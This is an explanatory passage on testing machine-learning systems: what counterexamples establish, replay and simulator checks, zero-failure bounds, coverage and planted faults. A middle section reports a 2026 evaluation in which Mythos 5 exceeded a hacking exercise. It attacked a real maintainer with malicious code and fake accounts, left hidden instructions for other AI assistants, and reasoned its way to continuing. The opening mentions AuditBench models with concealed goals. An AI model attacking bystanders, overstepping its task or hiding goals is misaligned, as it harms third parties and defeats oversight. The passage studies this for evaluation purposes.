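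Researchers can measure what an auditor misses by giving it models with known faults, much as planted counterexamples test a verifier. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, which the models do not disclose when asked. They used them to compare tools for an auditing agent. Such a test measures how well an auditor finds planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

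## What a found failure establishes

A valid counterexample refutes the claim that a particular model never violates a given property on a given set of inputs. For the two-neuron network with c = 1.9, the input (1, 0) refutes this claim, and no later evidence can restore it. The result does not automatically apply to other models, because the same input is safe with c = 2.1. The counterexample also doesn't refute the claim that the network fails less than once in a million inputs, since that claim allows for some failures.

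Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes both kinds of claim as formulas. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the assumptions about the system's surroundings, and let G(i, M(i)) mean that the output of the system M is acceptable for that input. The strict claim is

for all i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)).

The statistical claim is

P(G(i, M(i)) given A(i)) ≥ AC,

where i follows the operating distribution and AC is a threshold such as 0.999999. One counterexample refutes the strict claim. For the statistical claim, it shows only that the failure probability is at least that input's own share of real use, which may be close to zero. Burton thinks nobody can prove the strict claim for a realistic system, and so builds safety arguments on the statistical one. A counterexample may therefore refute something that the developer never claimed.

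The strength of a failure as evidence about the failure probability depends on how the assessor found it. Suppose that one of 1,000 inputs drawn at random from the operating distribution causes a failure. If the true failure probability were one in a million, the chance of this would be about 0.1%, so the failure is strong evidence against a claim that the probability is that low. If a gradient attack finds the same input, the failure is not evidence against that claim, because the attack searches for such inputs however rare they are.

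Several further premises separate "the search found x" from "the system is unsafe in use", and each needs its own evidence.

### Whether the violation is harmful

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tests an emergency braking system that must always keep a car more than 5 metres from the obstacle ahead. A run in which the car stops 4.9 metres away is a counterexample, although the car does not crash and nobody is harmed. An engineer would still want to know that the system can use up part of the buffer.

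Some requirements are too vague to determine whether a run is a failure. Burton's example is "detect a pedestrian in the road". Before this can be tested, someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and how well hidden the system must still detect one, and how many wrong answers in a row it may give before the car does something unsafe. Until then, two engineers can look at a picture of a leg behind a parked van and disagree about whether the classifier has failed.

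A developer can exploit this by calling any property too strict once a search finds a violation, though sometimes the developer will be right. Agreeing on the property before the search makes this objection harder to raise. The assessor can also repeat the search with a narrower definition of failure, such as contact at more than 10 km/h. If that search also finds a failure, the argument about the 5 metres no longer matters.

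The judge of failure can also be wrong, and a search tends to find cases that the judge wrongly labels as failures. A search usually returns few enough counterexamples for people to check each one, so the premise that the judge is right is often the easiest to test.

### Whether the failure replays

The organisers of the yearly competition among falsification tools rerun the inputs that the tools report. Khandait and colleagues describe three checks: whether the input was in the permitted range, whether the run really violates the requirement, and whether the reported margin agrees with that verdict. In 2026, some of the reported counterexamples did not pass these checks.

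One benchmark, a fuel controller, permits only throttle angles below 61.2 degrees in its normal mode. The tool ARIsTEO found counterexamples with angles just under the limit, but the file format for reporting results rounded the angles to exactly 61.2, so the checking program rejected the counterexamples as invalid. Khandait and colleagues concluded that the tool and the checker were both correct and that the file format had caused the disagreement.

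FalCAuN, another tool, had trouble because it samples the system only at fixed times, which were five seconds apart in a benchmark about a line of five cars. One requirement there is that, from any time in the first 65 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must reach at least 8 within 30 seconds and stay at least that wide for five seconds. If the gap is wide enough only from second 12 to second 18 in the first half-minute, the requirement holds at the start of the run. But a tool that checks only at seconds 10, 15 and 20 detects the wide gap only at second 15 and reports a violation. Coarse sampling can therefore produce false violations of "eventually" requirements, as well as miss real violations of "always" requirements.

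Competitions among neural-network verifiers have similar numerical problems. Some tools in the 2025 round submitted counterexamples whose stated outputs were missing or differed from what the organisers computed. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored the stated outputs and ran each network again on the submitted input. Because the outputs still varied slightly with the hardware, the organisers scored the results under two tolerances for numerical error. Under their alternative scoring, NNV and nnenum, fifth and sixth in the official ranking, changed places.

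A failure that depends on the last decimal place is still real if the car or aircraft uses the same hardware as the test, so the most relevant replay is on the computer that will run the system. The size of the violation also helps show whether a failure could be due to rounding. With c = 1.9, the input (1, 0) has a margin of −0.1, which is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the usual rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. The input (0.95000001, 0) is also a counterexample in exact arithmetic, but its margin is only −0.00000002, and rounding could easily remove it.

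When chance affects the outcome, a single replay is weak evidence of how often an input fails. An input that causes a failure in one run out of 20 will pass five replays in a row 77% of the time. An engineer who saves the random seed can reproduce the original run exactly, then rerun the same input with new seeds to estimate how often it fails.

### Whether the input can occur

A search can try any input its designers allow. The competition's automatic-transmission benchmark allows full throttle and full brake at the same time. One requirement is that the car stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. ATheNA, a tool that lets engineers add their own guidance to the search, looks for violations by applying full brake while varying the throttle between roughly 0% and 50%. People rarely drive like that, although a panicking driver might. The resulting counterexample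 is valid, but its relevance depends on whether the input set should have included such driving.

In Burton's formula, the strict claim holds for any input that breaks the assumption A(i), however badly the system behaves. A developer could therefore dismiss any counterexample by adding an assumption that excludes it. Burton answers that the assumptions need their own safety argument, showing that they are true and stay true during operation. If a developer assumes that braking and acceleration never happen simultaneously, for instance, something in the car should prevent it.

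When a model fails on a generated image, it is often unclear whether the image depicts anything at all, as with the nonsense pictures that evolutionary search produced. Riccio and Tonella studied this problem in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2023), using five test generators, three classification tasks and 220 human assessors. Automated checkers accepted 84% of the generated inputs as valid. However, a valid input did not always keep its expected label, so a "misclassification" could be the correct answer. The checkers agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time and did worse on more detailed images.

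If 16% of the generated images are invalid, the failure count can be off by much more than 16%. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, of which 160 are invalid, and the classifier mislabels 200. All 160 invalid images may be among those 200, which would leave only 40 genuine failures. Invalid images are quite likely to be overrepresented among the failures, because a search for mislabelled images favours strange ones.

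In driving tests, a search for failures can produce collisions that no driver could avoid. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. If the search can place a pedestrian anywhere, it will soon put one 8 metres in front of the car, too close for any driver to stop in time. Calò, Arcaini and colleagues address this in *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020) by searching for a collision together with a different configuration of the same driving system that avoids it. Finding such a configuration proves that the collision was avoidable, but the search can miss one, so a collision may be avoidable even if none is found.

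Some collisions look unavoidable only because the test starts too late. At 30 km/h, the same car stops in a little over 4 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. If it was passing a row of parked vans, the mistake may have been driving at 50 km/h, and a test that begins with the car at that speed leaves out the choice of speed.

### Whether the simulator is right

The most direct evidence comes from repeating simulated failures with real vehicles. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues searched for dangerous cases in a simulator, then ran a selection of the simulated cases on a test track with a real self-driving car. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and one of them ended in a collision. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

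An unsafe result on the track was therefore about nine times as likely when the simulator result was unsafe, so the simulator is a good guide to what to test there. But more than a third of the simulator's failures did not appear on the track. These figures come from a small number of runs with one car, so they may not hold for another vehicle or simulator. Even a safe run on the track doesn't prove the system is safe, because a small difference in timing can turn a near miss into a collision.

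A failure found in one simulator can be checked in another, which costs less than hiring a test track. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and colleagues used the same search to test a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The search found dangerous situations in both. But when they ran identical scenarios in the two simulators, the cars and pedestrians moved differently, and different safety violations appeared. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. A failure that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk of one simulator, though both can share a simplification, such as a road that is always dry.

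An assessor with only one simulator can still vary the settings that are in doubt. Suppose a simulated car braking from 50 km/h hits a pedestrian because it needed another half metre to stop. If the simulator overstates the delay before braking by 0.1 seconds, the real car would start braking 1.4 metres earlier and stop in time. If the simulated car still hits the pedestrian at every plausible delay and road friction, the finding depends much less on the exact values.

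### From a component's error to a failure of the system

Many searches test a learned component by itself, usually an image classifier. A mislabelled image is a failure of the classifier, but it may do no harm to a car that uses it. Testing the whole car is harder because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and the search must also choose how the car moves.

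Dreossi and colleagues divide the work between two programs. One searches over the car and its surroundings, with a simple stand-in for the classifier. The other examines only the classifier. They proceed as follows:

1. The first program finds out which situations are safe with a perfect classifier, and which are safe with a classifier that is always wrong.
2. It selects the situations that are safe with the perfect classifier but unsafe with the wrong one. Dreossi and colleagues call these the *region of uncertainty*, because the classifier's answers can decide the outcome there.
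3. The second program samples images that belong to this region and looks for ones that the classifier mislabels.
4. The first program puts those errors back into the full simulation. If the car comes too close to the obstacle, the search has found a counterexample for the whole system. If not, the programs revise the region and try again until the budget runs out.

The first step separates problems with the classifier from problems elsewhere in the system. If a situation is unsafe even with a perfect classifier, the engineer should look at the brakes or the controller instead. If it is safe even with a classifier that is always wrong, misclassifying an image from it cannot cause a violation.

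One wrong answer from a classifier is often harmless. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second. Starting 20 metres away, its camera takes a picture every metre, and the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared as soon as the classifier recognises the obstacle. The car needs 6.25 metres to stop and must stay more than 5 metres away, so it has to start braking before it is 11.25 metres from the obstacle. The camera takes nine pictures before that point, from 20 metres down to 12, and the classifier only has to be right on one of them, so an attack that fools it on a single picture does not cause a violation.

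A classifier's errors on successive pictures are not independent. Nine pictures of the same grey lorry in the same fog are nearly the same picture, and a classifier that misses the lorry in the first may well miss it in the rest. Nine errors in a row can therefore occur more often than twice in a trillion approaches, which would be the rate if each picture had an independent 5% chance of an error. So Burton suggests that a requirement for a learned component should limit successive errors as well as the average error rate.

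The calculation also depends on the rest of the system. At 15 metres per second, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, so only the picture at 20 metres comes early enough, and a single error on that picture makes the whole system fail. Component failures that seem harmless are therefore worth recording, because a later change to the controller or the speed limit may make them dangerous.

### From one failure to a class of failures

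An engineer who has one counterexample wants to know what else will fail and why. Burton distinguishes the *triggering condition*, the kind of input that brings out an error, from the *insufficiency* in the model that the input exposes, and from the cause of that insufficiency. For example, a car's pedestrian classifier might miss people at dusk (the triggering condition) because it is poor at recognising low-contrast shapes (the insufficiency), perhaps because its training data contained few evening pictures (the cause). An engineer who knows only the triggering condition can keep the car off the road at dusk, but improving the classifier requires knowing more about why it fails.

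The simplest way to look for a triggering condition is to change one thing at a time. Suppose a search on the two-neuron network with c = 1.9 returns (1, 0.9). If x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ varies from −1 to 1, the margin is −0.1 everywhere, so x₂ makes no difference. If x₂ stays at 0.9 and x₁ falls, the failure disappears once x₁ is below 0.95. The engineer now knows that large values of x₁ cause the failure, whether or not the input is near a corner.

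Some counterexamples, like the planted failures in SoundnessBench, occupy only a tiny region of the input space. Ordinary use would almost never reach such a region, so the main danger is someone who searches for it. At the other extreme, the ring attack on KataGo worked in a whole class of positions.

Changing one condition at a time has two limits. In a large model, two conditions may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together. And even a perfect list of triggering conditions describes when the model fails, but doesn't explain how training produced the failure. Both limits appear in the most closely studied failure of a language model so far.

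### A language model that attacked a real project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

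*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which means getting malicious code into software that the intended target will use. It submitted such code to an open-source project whose maintainer had no connection with the exercise, and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

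In this counterexample the model attacked a real person over the internet, so there is no need to argue that a simulator was realistic or that the input could occur. There is also little dispute that the model violated a safety property. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic itself considered the behaviour severe, and an attack counts as a violation even if it fails because the victim is careful.

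The Institute points out, however, that the test conditions do not reflect commercial use of the model, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. The nine runs in 43 are therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. But Anthropic had separately found four incidents in tests by another evaluator, where a configuration error connected Claude to the internet although its instructions said it was offline. When Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, it found no others as severe.

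During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its victims as "personas", as if the Institute had invented them for the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the run with different information.

When a long task produces more text than a model can take in, the model writes a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the task from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another program without internet access simulated the results of its actions. The researchers tested nine different numbers of clarifications, with 25 runs for each. In separate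 copies of the run, they stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. It still went on attacking, and did so in all 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be as low as 86% without that section and anywhere from 3% to 31% with it, at 95% confidence, but the difference is still far too large to be chance. The explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour much more than the clarifications did.

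These results are strong evidence against an honest mistake, but they do not show that Mythos 5 was thinking about the harm while it was attacking. A direct question draws attention to the maintainer, whereas a model working on a task may never consider the harm. The answers also depended on the question's wording. Six of seven models gave answers that conflicted with their behaviour when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, but only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear conflict when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

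When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited a project file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers have such files. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although the model came out in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". They drew up the list from answers they had already seen, so they may have overlooked other kinds of error. But carelessness alone would probably have produced some bad arguments in the other direction, and Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well.

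To find out whether the failure belonged to a wider class, the researchers wrote 100 other simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. Each exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
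| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The behaviour therefore occurs in multiple runs and in models from more than one company. The low rates are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 when it stopped, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short.

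Newer Anthropic models usually stopped because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models behave better or only recognise the test. Unlike a car's braking software, a language model may behave differently because it has noticed that a situation is simulated.

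The same problem can make a model look worse. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might not attack a target it took to be real. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that its instructions ruled out such attacks anyway, and that Mythos 5 had also called its victims simulated when they were real. They recommend that evaluators count such failures as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

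Nobody yet knows why Mythos 5 reasons in this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported it. They call their evidence for this indirect, because they had no detailed information about the training. They also relied on the reasoning the models wrote down, which may not reflect what determined the models' actions. Anthropic, which has the training records, found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in its own incidents. A direct test would be to train otherwise similar models with and without the suspected reward, then replay the same summary with each.

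## What a search that finds nothing establishes

When a search ends without a counterexample, either the input set contains no failures or the search missed one. If the assessor drew the inputs at random from the operating distribution, the number tested gives a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. Guided searches, such as gradient attacks and genetic algorithms, are often much better at finding failures, but finding none this way gives no such bound.

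### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an assessor draws N independent inputs from the operating distribution and none of them fails. If the failure probability is P, each input passes with probability 1 − P, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − P)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the value of P at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − P)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives P ≈ 3/N.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. A bound of 0.001 takes 2,995 samples without a failure, or about 3,000. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to about 6.3/N.

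Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages that appears in many machine-learning guarantees, asks for far more samples. According to the inequality, the chance that the observed failure rate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). With ε = 0.001 and a 5% chance of error, this gives

N = ln 40 / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.84 million.

Counting only errors in the dangerous direction lowers the figure to 1.5 million, which is still 500 times the exact answer. The inequality has to hold for every possible failure rate, including one half, where the observed rate varies most from sample to sample. The observed rate varies much less when failures are very rare, and the exact calculation accounts for this.

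The exact bound holds only if the samples are independent and the test detects every failure. Three thousand frames from one drive count as far fewer than 3,000 independent samples, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If a judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/N to 6/N.

### Driving and flying

For the most serious failures, getting even the 3/N bound low enough takes an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the bound to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

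Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Bounding the rate of less serious events takes less driving. There were about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound the car's injury rate at that level, and the fleet could drive them in about two months. But a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still have a rare fault that causes deaths.

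*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a stricter requirement for critical flight software, at most one failure in a billion hours. Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

They also asked what an assessor with no prior opinion about the failure rate should believe after t hours without a failure. The chance of surviving another s hours is then t/(t + s), so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of surviving another year.

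An assessor can start with more confidence than that, for example because the developers have a good record. But to conclude after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing that the system has even odds of surviving a million hours, the assessor must start with as much confidence as another 999,000 failure-free hours would provide. Nearly all the assurance then comes from that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice or experience with similar systems could justify so much confidence.

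### Why a guided search gives no such bound

An assessor who applies the formula to a guided search can get a bound that is too low, as the two-neuron network with c = 1.98 shows. A gradient search that starts at (−0.5, 0.1) never moves, because the gradient there is zero, so 10,000 runs all test the same safe input. The formula would give a bound of 0.03%, but 0.5% of the square fails. Most guided searches move, but each input still depends on the results of earlier ones, and the inputs do not follow the operating distribution.

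Random restarts are independent of each other, but they measure only how often the attack succeeds. If 300 restarts all end without finding a failure, the chance that another restart finds one is probably below 1%. Masked gradients can make that chance very low even when the model has many failures.

A guided search that finds no failures can still be strong evidence that the system has none. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a failure. If the search misses existing failures 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If it misses them 80% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. The assessor therefore needs to know the miss rate, but cannot learn it from the search itself. As a precaution, the assessor can spend part of the budget on plain random samples, since the 3/N bound holds for those samples regardless of the guided search.

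### One competition, very different miss rates

The 2026 falsification competition described by Khandait and colleagues shows how much the miss rate depends on the combination of search method and system. Seven of its twelve systems involve a neural network: the levitating magnet, the steam condenser and five synthetic benchmarks. Each synthetic benchmark is itself a trained network, which *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) identifies as an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The two requirements compared below concern a car with an automatic transmission and a line of five cars, both with conventional controllers, so the results are evidence about search methods rather than learned models.

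The first requirement, AT1, is the one described earlier, that a car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. The second, CC4, concerns the gap between the last two cars in the line. For each search, the table shows how many of ten trials found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials. All results are for inputs in a fixed format that holds each value constant for several seconds.

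| Search | AT1 (speed) | CC4 (gap between cars) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 0 | 0 |
| ARIsTEO | 0 | 0 |
| ATheNA | 0 | 1 (557) |
| CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 8 (43.6) |
| ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 8 (522.8) |
| ConBO-LS | 5 (763) | 1 (373) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (1) | no result |
| Part-X | 10 (30.5) | 0 |

The organisers' checker confirmed every failure counted here. Most trials had a limit of 1,500 simulations, but the limit was 100 for CRLFal and 2,000 for Part-X. For ConBO-LS, the 1,500 simulations were split among all the requirements for a system. Its averages in the table differ from the published averages of 1,131.7 and 1,387.3 because the published ones apparently count each unsuccessful trial as 1,500 simulations. On CC4, for example, ConBO-LS succeeded only once, so the average and median over successful trials should be equal, but the published median is 1,500. Removing the nine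 unsuccessful trials from the published average of 1,387.3 leaves one success at about simulation 373.

On AT1, uniform sampling found no failures in 15,000 simulations, while GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found a failure in its first simulation in all ten trials. These results are compatible. By the zero-failure bound, failures probably occupy less than 0.02% of the input set. The car barely exceeds 120 even at full throttle, so a failure needs high throttle and little braking for the whole 20 seconds. The fixed format has four throttle values and four brake values in that period. If each throttle value had to be in the top tenth of its range and each brake value in the bottom tenth, a random input would have a 1 in 100 million chance of qualifying.

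A language model can try that corner first if the prompt identifies which input is the throttle. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested this with a small model, GPT-5 nano, on the same speed requirement. When the prompt listed the inputs only by number, the model took 25.2 simulations on average and failed to find a violation in one of ten trials. When the prompt included the signal names and the requirement, it found a violation in every trial, after 1.4 simulations on average.

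The advantage disappears where names are less helpful. On the magnet's neural controller, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' main system, which uses a larger model, found a failure in only one of ten trials of 100 simulations each. Uniform sampling found one in all ten of its trials, after an average of 38.6 simulations. GLLMPro also did worse than uniform sampling on a requirement that combines three limits on the car's speed at low engine speeds, needing an average of 350.8 simulations compared with 149.0. An assessor who had seen only the AT1 results would greatly overestimate how much it means when a language model's search finds nothing in these two cases.

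CC4 is difficult for a different reason. The searcher controls only the first car, but the requirement concerns the gap between the fourth and the fifth. To violate it, the searcher has to make that gap fall below 8 at least once in every five-second stretch for half a minute. CRLFal is a reinforcement-learning adversary that receives a reward during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation, so it can learn which inputs helped without waiting for the final margin. That may explain why it did well on CC4, where a violation requires repeated drops in the gap.

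Results also depend on which tools enter. In the 2025 round, a tool called FReaK found a violation of the requirement for the steam condenser's neural controller in all ten trials, using 45.1 simulations on average (Khandait, Lyu et al., 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). FReaK did not enter in 2026, and no other tool found a violation. Someone who read only the 2026 results might conclude that no tool had ever found one.

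### An upper bound of zero

Unlike most guided searches, Part-X also estimates how much of the input set fails. For CC4 it found no failures and reported a 95% upper bound of exactly zero. ATheNA, CRLFal, ForeSee and ConBO-LS did find failures, so the bound is wrong if read as a claim that none exist. Part-X reported the same bound when the tools could choose their own input format, although in that setting ATheNA falsified CC4 in two trials and ForeSee in eight. FalCAuN also reported ten successes there, but the checker did not confirm them.

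*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) divides the input set into boxes, runs simulations in each, and fits a Gaussian process that predicts the margin elsewhere in the box. If the prediction is certain enough, the program labels the box safe or failing. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats. The final estimate is the share of the input set's volume that the fitted models predict will fail, which would equal the failure probability only if all inputs were equally likely in use.

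In 2021, Pedrielli and colleagues calculated the 95% bounds from how much the estimate varied over 50 repetitions of the whole procedure. The competition entry may have done the same with its ten trials, which would explain a bound of zero. When every trial estimates that nothing fails, the estimates do not vary, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. It does not allow for the possibility that all ten trials missed the same failures. The cross-entropy method's estimates for the pendulum had the same weakness, since they agreed closely but were all too low.

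All ten trials could easily have missed failures. The fixed format for CC4 has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values, and halving each value's range once would create about a trillion boxes. Part-X had 2,000 simulations per trial and needed at least 20 in each box it had not yet classified, so its models had to predict the margin over huge regions from very few points. Pedrielli and colleagues also prove limits on Part-X's classification error, but only under assumptions such as a margin that is smooth within each region and a Gaussian process whose settings are known in advance.

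Part-X reported an upper bound of zero for some requirements even though it had found inputs that violated them. One of these, AT52, requires the car to stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With inputs in the fixed format, Part-X found a failure in all ten trials. Uniform sampling needed 74.1 simulations on average to find one, so roughly 1.3% of the input set fails. The error probably comes from the fitted Gaussian processes, which represent the margin as a smooth function. Gears change in whole steps, so the actual margin is flat in some places and changes abruptly in others. Comparing the bounds with the search results would have caught the error, because once a search has found a failure, an upper bound of zero is either wrong or rounded down from a tiny positive number.

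The method can work well on smaller problems. Pedrielli and colleagues tested an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, varying only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. From a starting altitude of 2,338.4 feet, Part-X's guided search found failures in four of 50 repetitions and gave an upper bound on the failure rate of about nine in a million. Uniform sampling found none in 250,000 simulations, which gives a similar bound of 12 in a million but doesn't show that failures exist.

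### Residual risk in software testing

Software engineers face a similar question in deciding when to stop *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) defines the *residual risk* as the probability that the next input reveals a bug. This is at most the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next input reaches code that no earlier input has reached. The bound assumes that a new bug lies in new code, so it does not account for a bug that appears only when code that has already run many times receives an unusual value.

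The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses the Good-Turing method to estimate the risk that the next input will show a behaviour not seen before. The estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. For example, if 10,000 random inputs are run through a program and five paths are each followed only once, the estimated chance that the next input follows a new path is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The reasoning is that if any one of these inputs had arrived last, its path would have been new only if no other input had followed it, which is true of five of the 10,000.

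Engineers can apply the same idea to lines of code, but one rare input may reach 50 new lines at once. The expected number of new lines per input is still an upper limit on the chance of reaching any new line, but it can be much higher than that chance.

The estimate is useful because it falls as a campaign stops producing anything new, even if the campaign has found no bugs. But it assumes that all the inputs come from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and mutate them, so the distribution changes during the search. The standard estimate therefore has the same problem with guided searches as the zero-failure bound, and researchers are still working on corrections.

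### Coverage of a neural network

Code coverage is little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. Later measures either divide each neuron's output range into sections and count those the tests reach, or count combinations of active neurons.

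The two-neuron network shows that tests can reach full coverage and still miss failures. The single input (0.2, 0.1) activates both neurons, so one test gives 100% neuron coverage. Adding (0.1, 0.5), (0.1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.1) covers all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. With c = 1.98, all four tests pass but miss the failures at the right-hand edge. A verifier that splits on the same four combinations does much better, because it finds the lowest margin in each one instead of testing a single point.

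In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested neuron coverage on image classifiers and a driving model. They generated tests with and without a reward for higher coverage. Higher coverage came with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a narrower range of predicted labels. Other critics point out that adversarial examples and ordinary images can activate much the same neurons, so a coverage score may not distinguish a test set that contains failures from one that doesn't.

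Coverage of conditions in the outside world is easier to interpret, because engineers can easily see that a driving test has never included rain at night and add it. But a single safe run in rain at night covers that category, just as (0.2, 0.1) covers its combination of neurons, even though other runs in the same category might fail. Coverage is therefore a good way to detect incomplete testing, but even when it is high, it is only weak evidence that failures are absent.

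### Planting failures to measure the search

An assessor can estimate a search's miss rate by running it on models known to have failures. SoundnessBench does this for verifiers, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) does it for attacks on image classifiers.

One test of an attack keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer. For each chosen image, the test generates many slightly altered copies within the perturbation budget. It then trains a new last layer to give one label to the original and most of the copies, and a different label to one or more copies near the limit of that budget. The copies with the different label are adversarial examples by construction. The test then runs the attack from the original evaluation on this modified network. If the attack cannot find an adversarial example that is known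 to exist, its failure to break the original defence is poor evidence that the defence works.

They applied the test to 13 published defences that other researchers had since broken. In 11 cases, the original attack failed the test, while the stronger attacks that had broken those defences passed. Had they run the test, most of the developers would therefore have learned before publication that their attacks were too weak. The test is also more informative than trying the attack on an undefended model, because it keeps the parts of the network that might mask gradients.

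The zero-failure bound also applies when testing the search itself. If a search finds all 60 independently planted failures, its miss rate is below 5% at 95% confidence, but only for failures like the planted ones. Passing this test is less conclusive than failing it, because a search could find every planted change of label and still miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

### Testing a language model only once

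Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes on a request once may fail on another try. Angell and colleagues found this when they sampled thousands of answers to each request. If a model has a 95% chance of passing on each try, independent of the other tries, it would pass five times in a row only 77% of the time.

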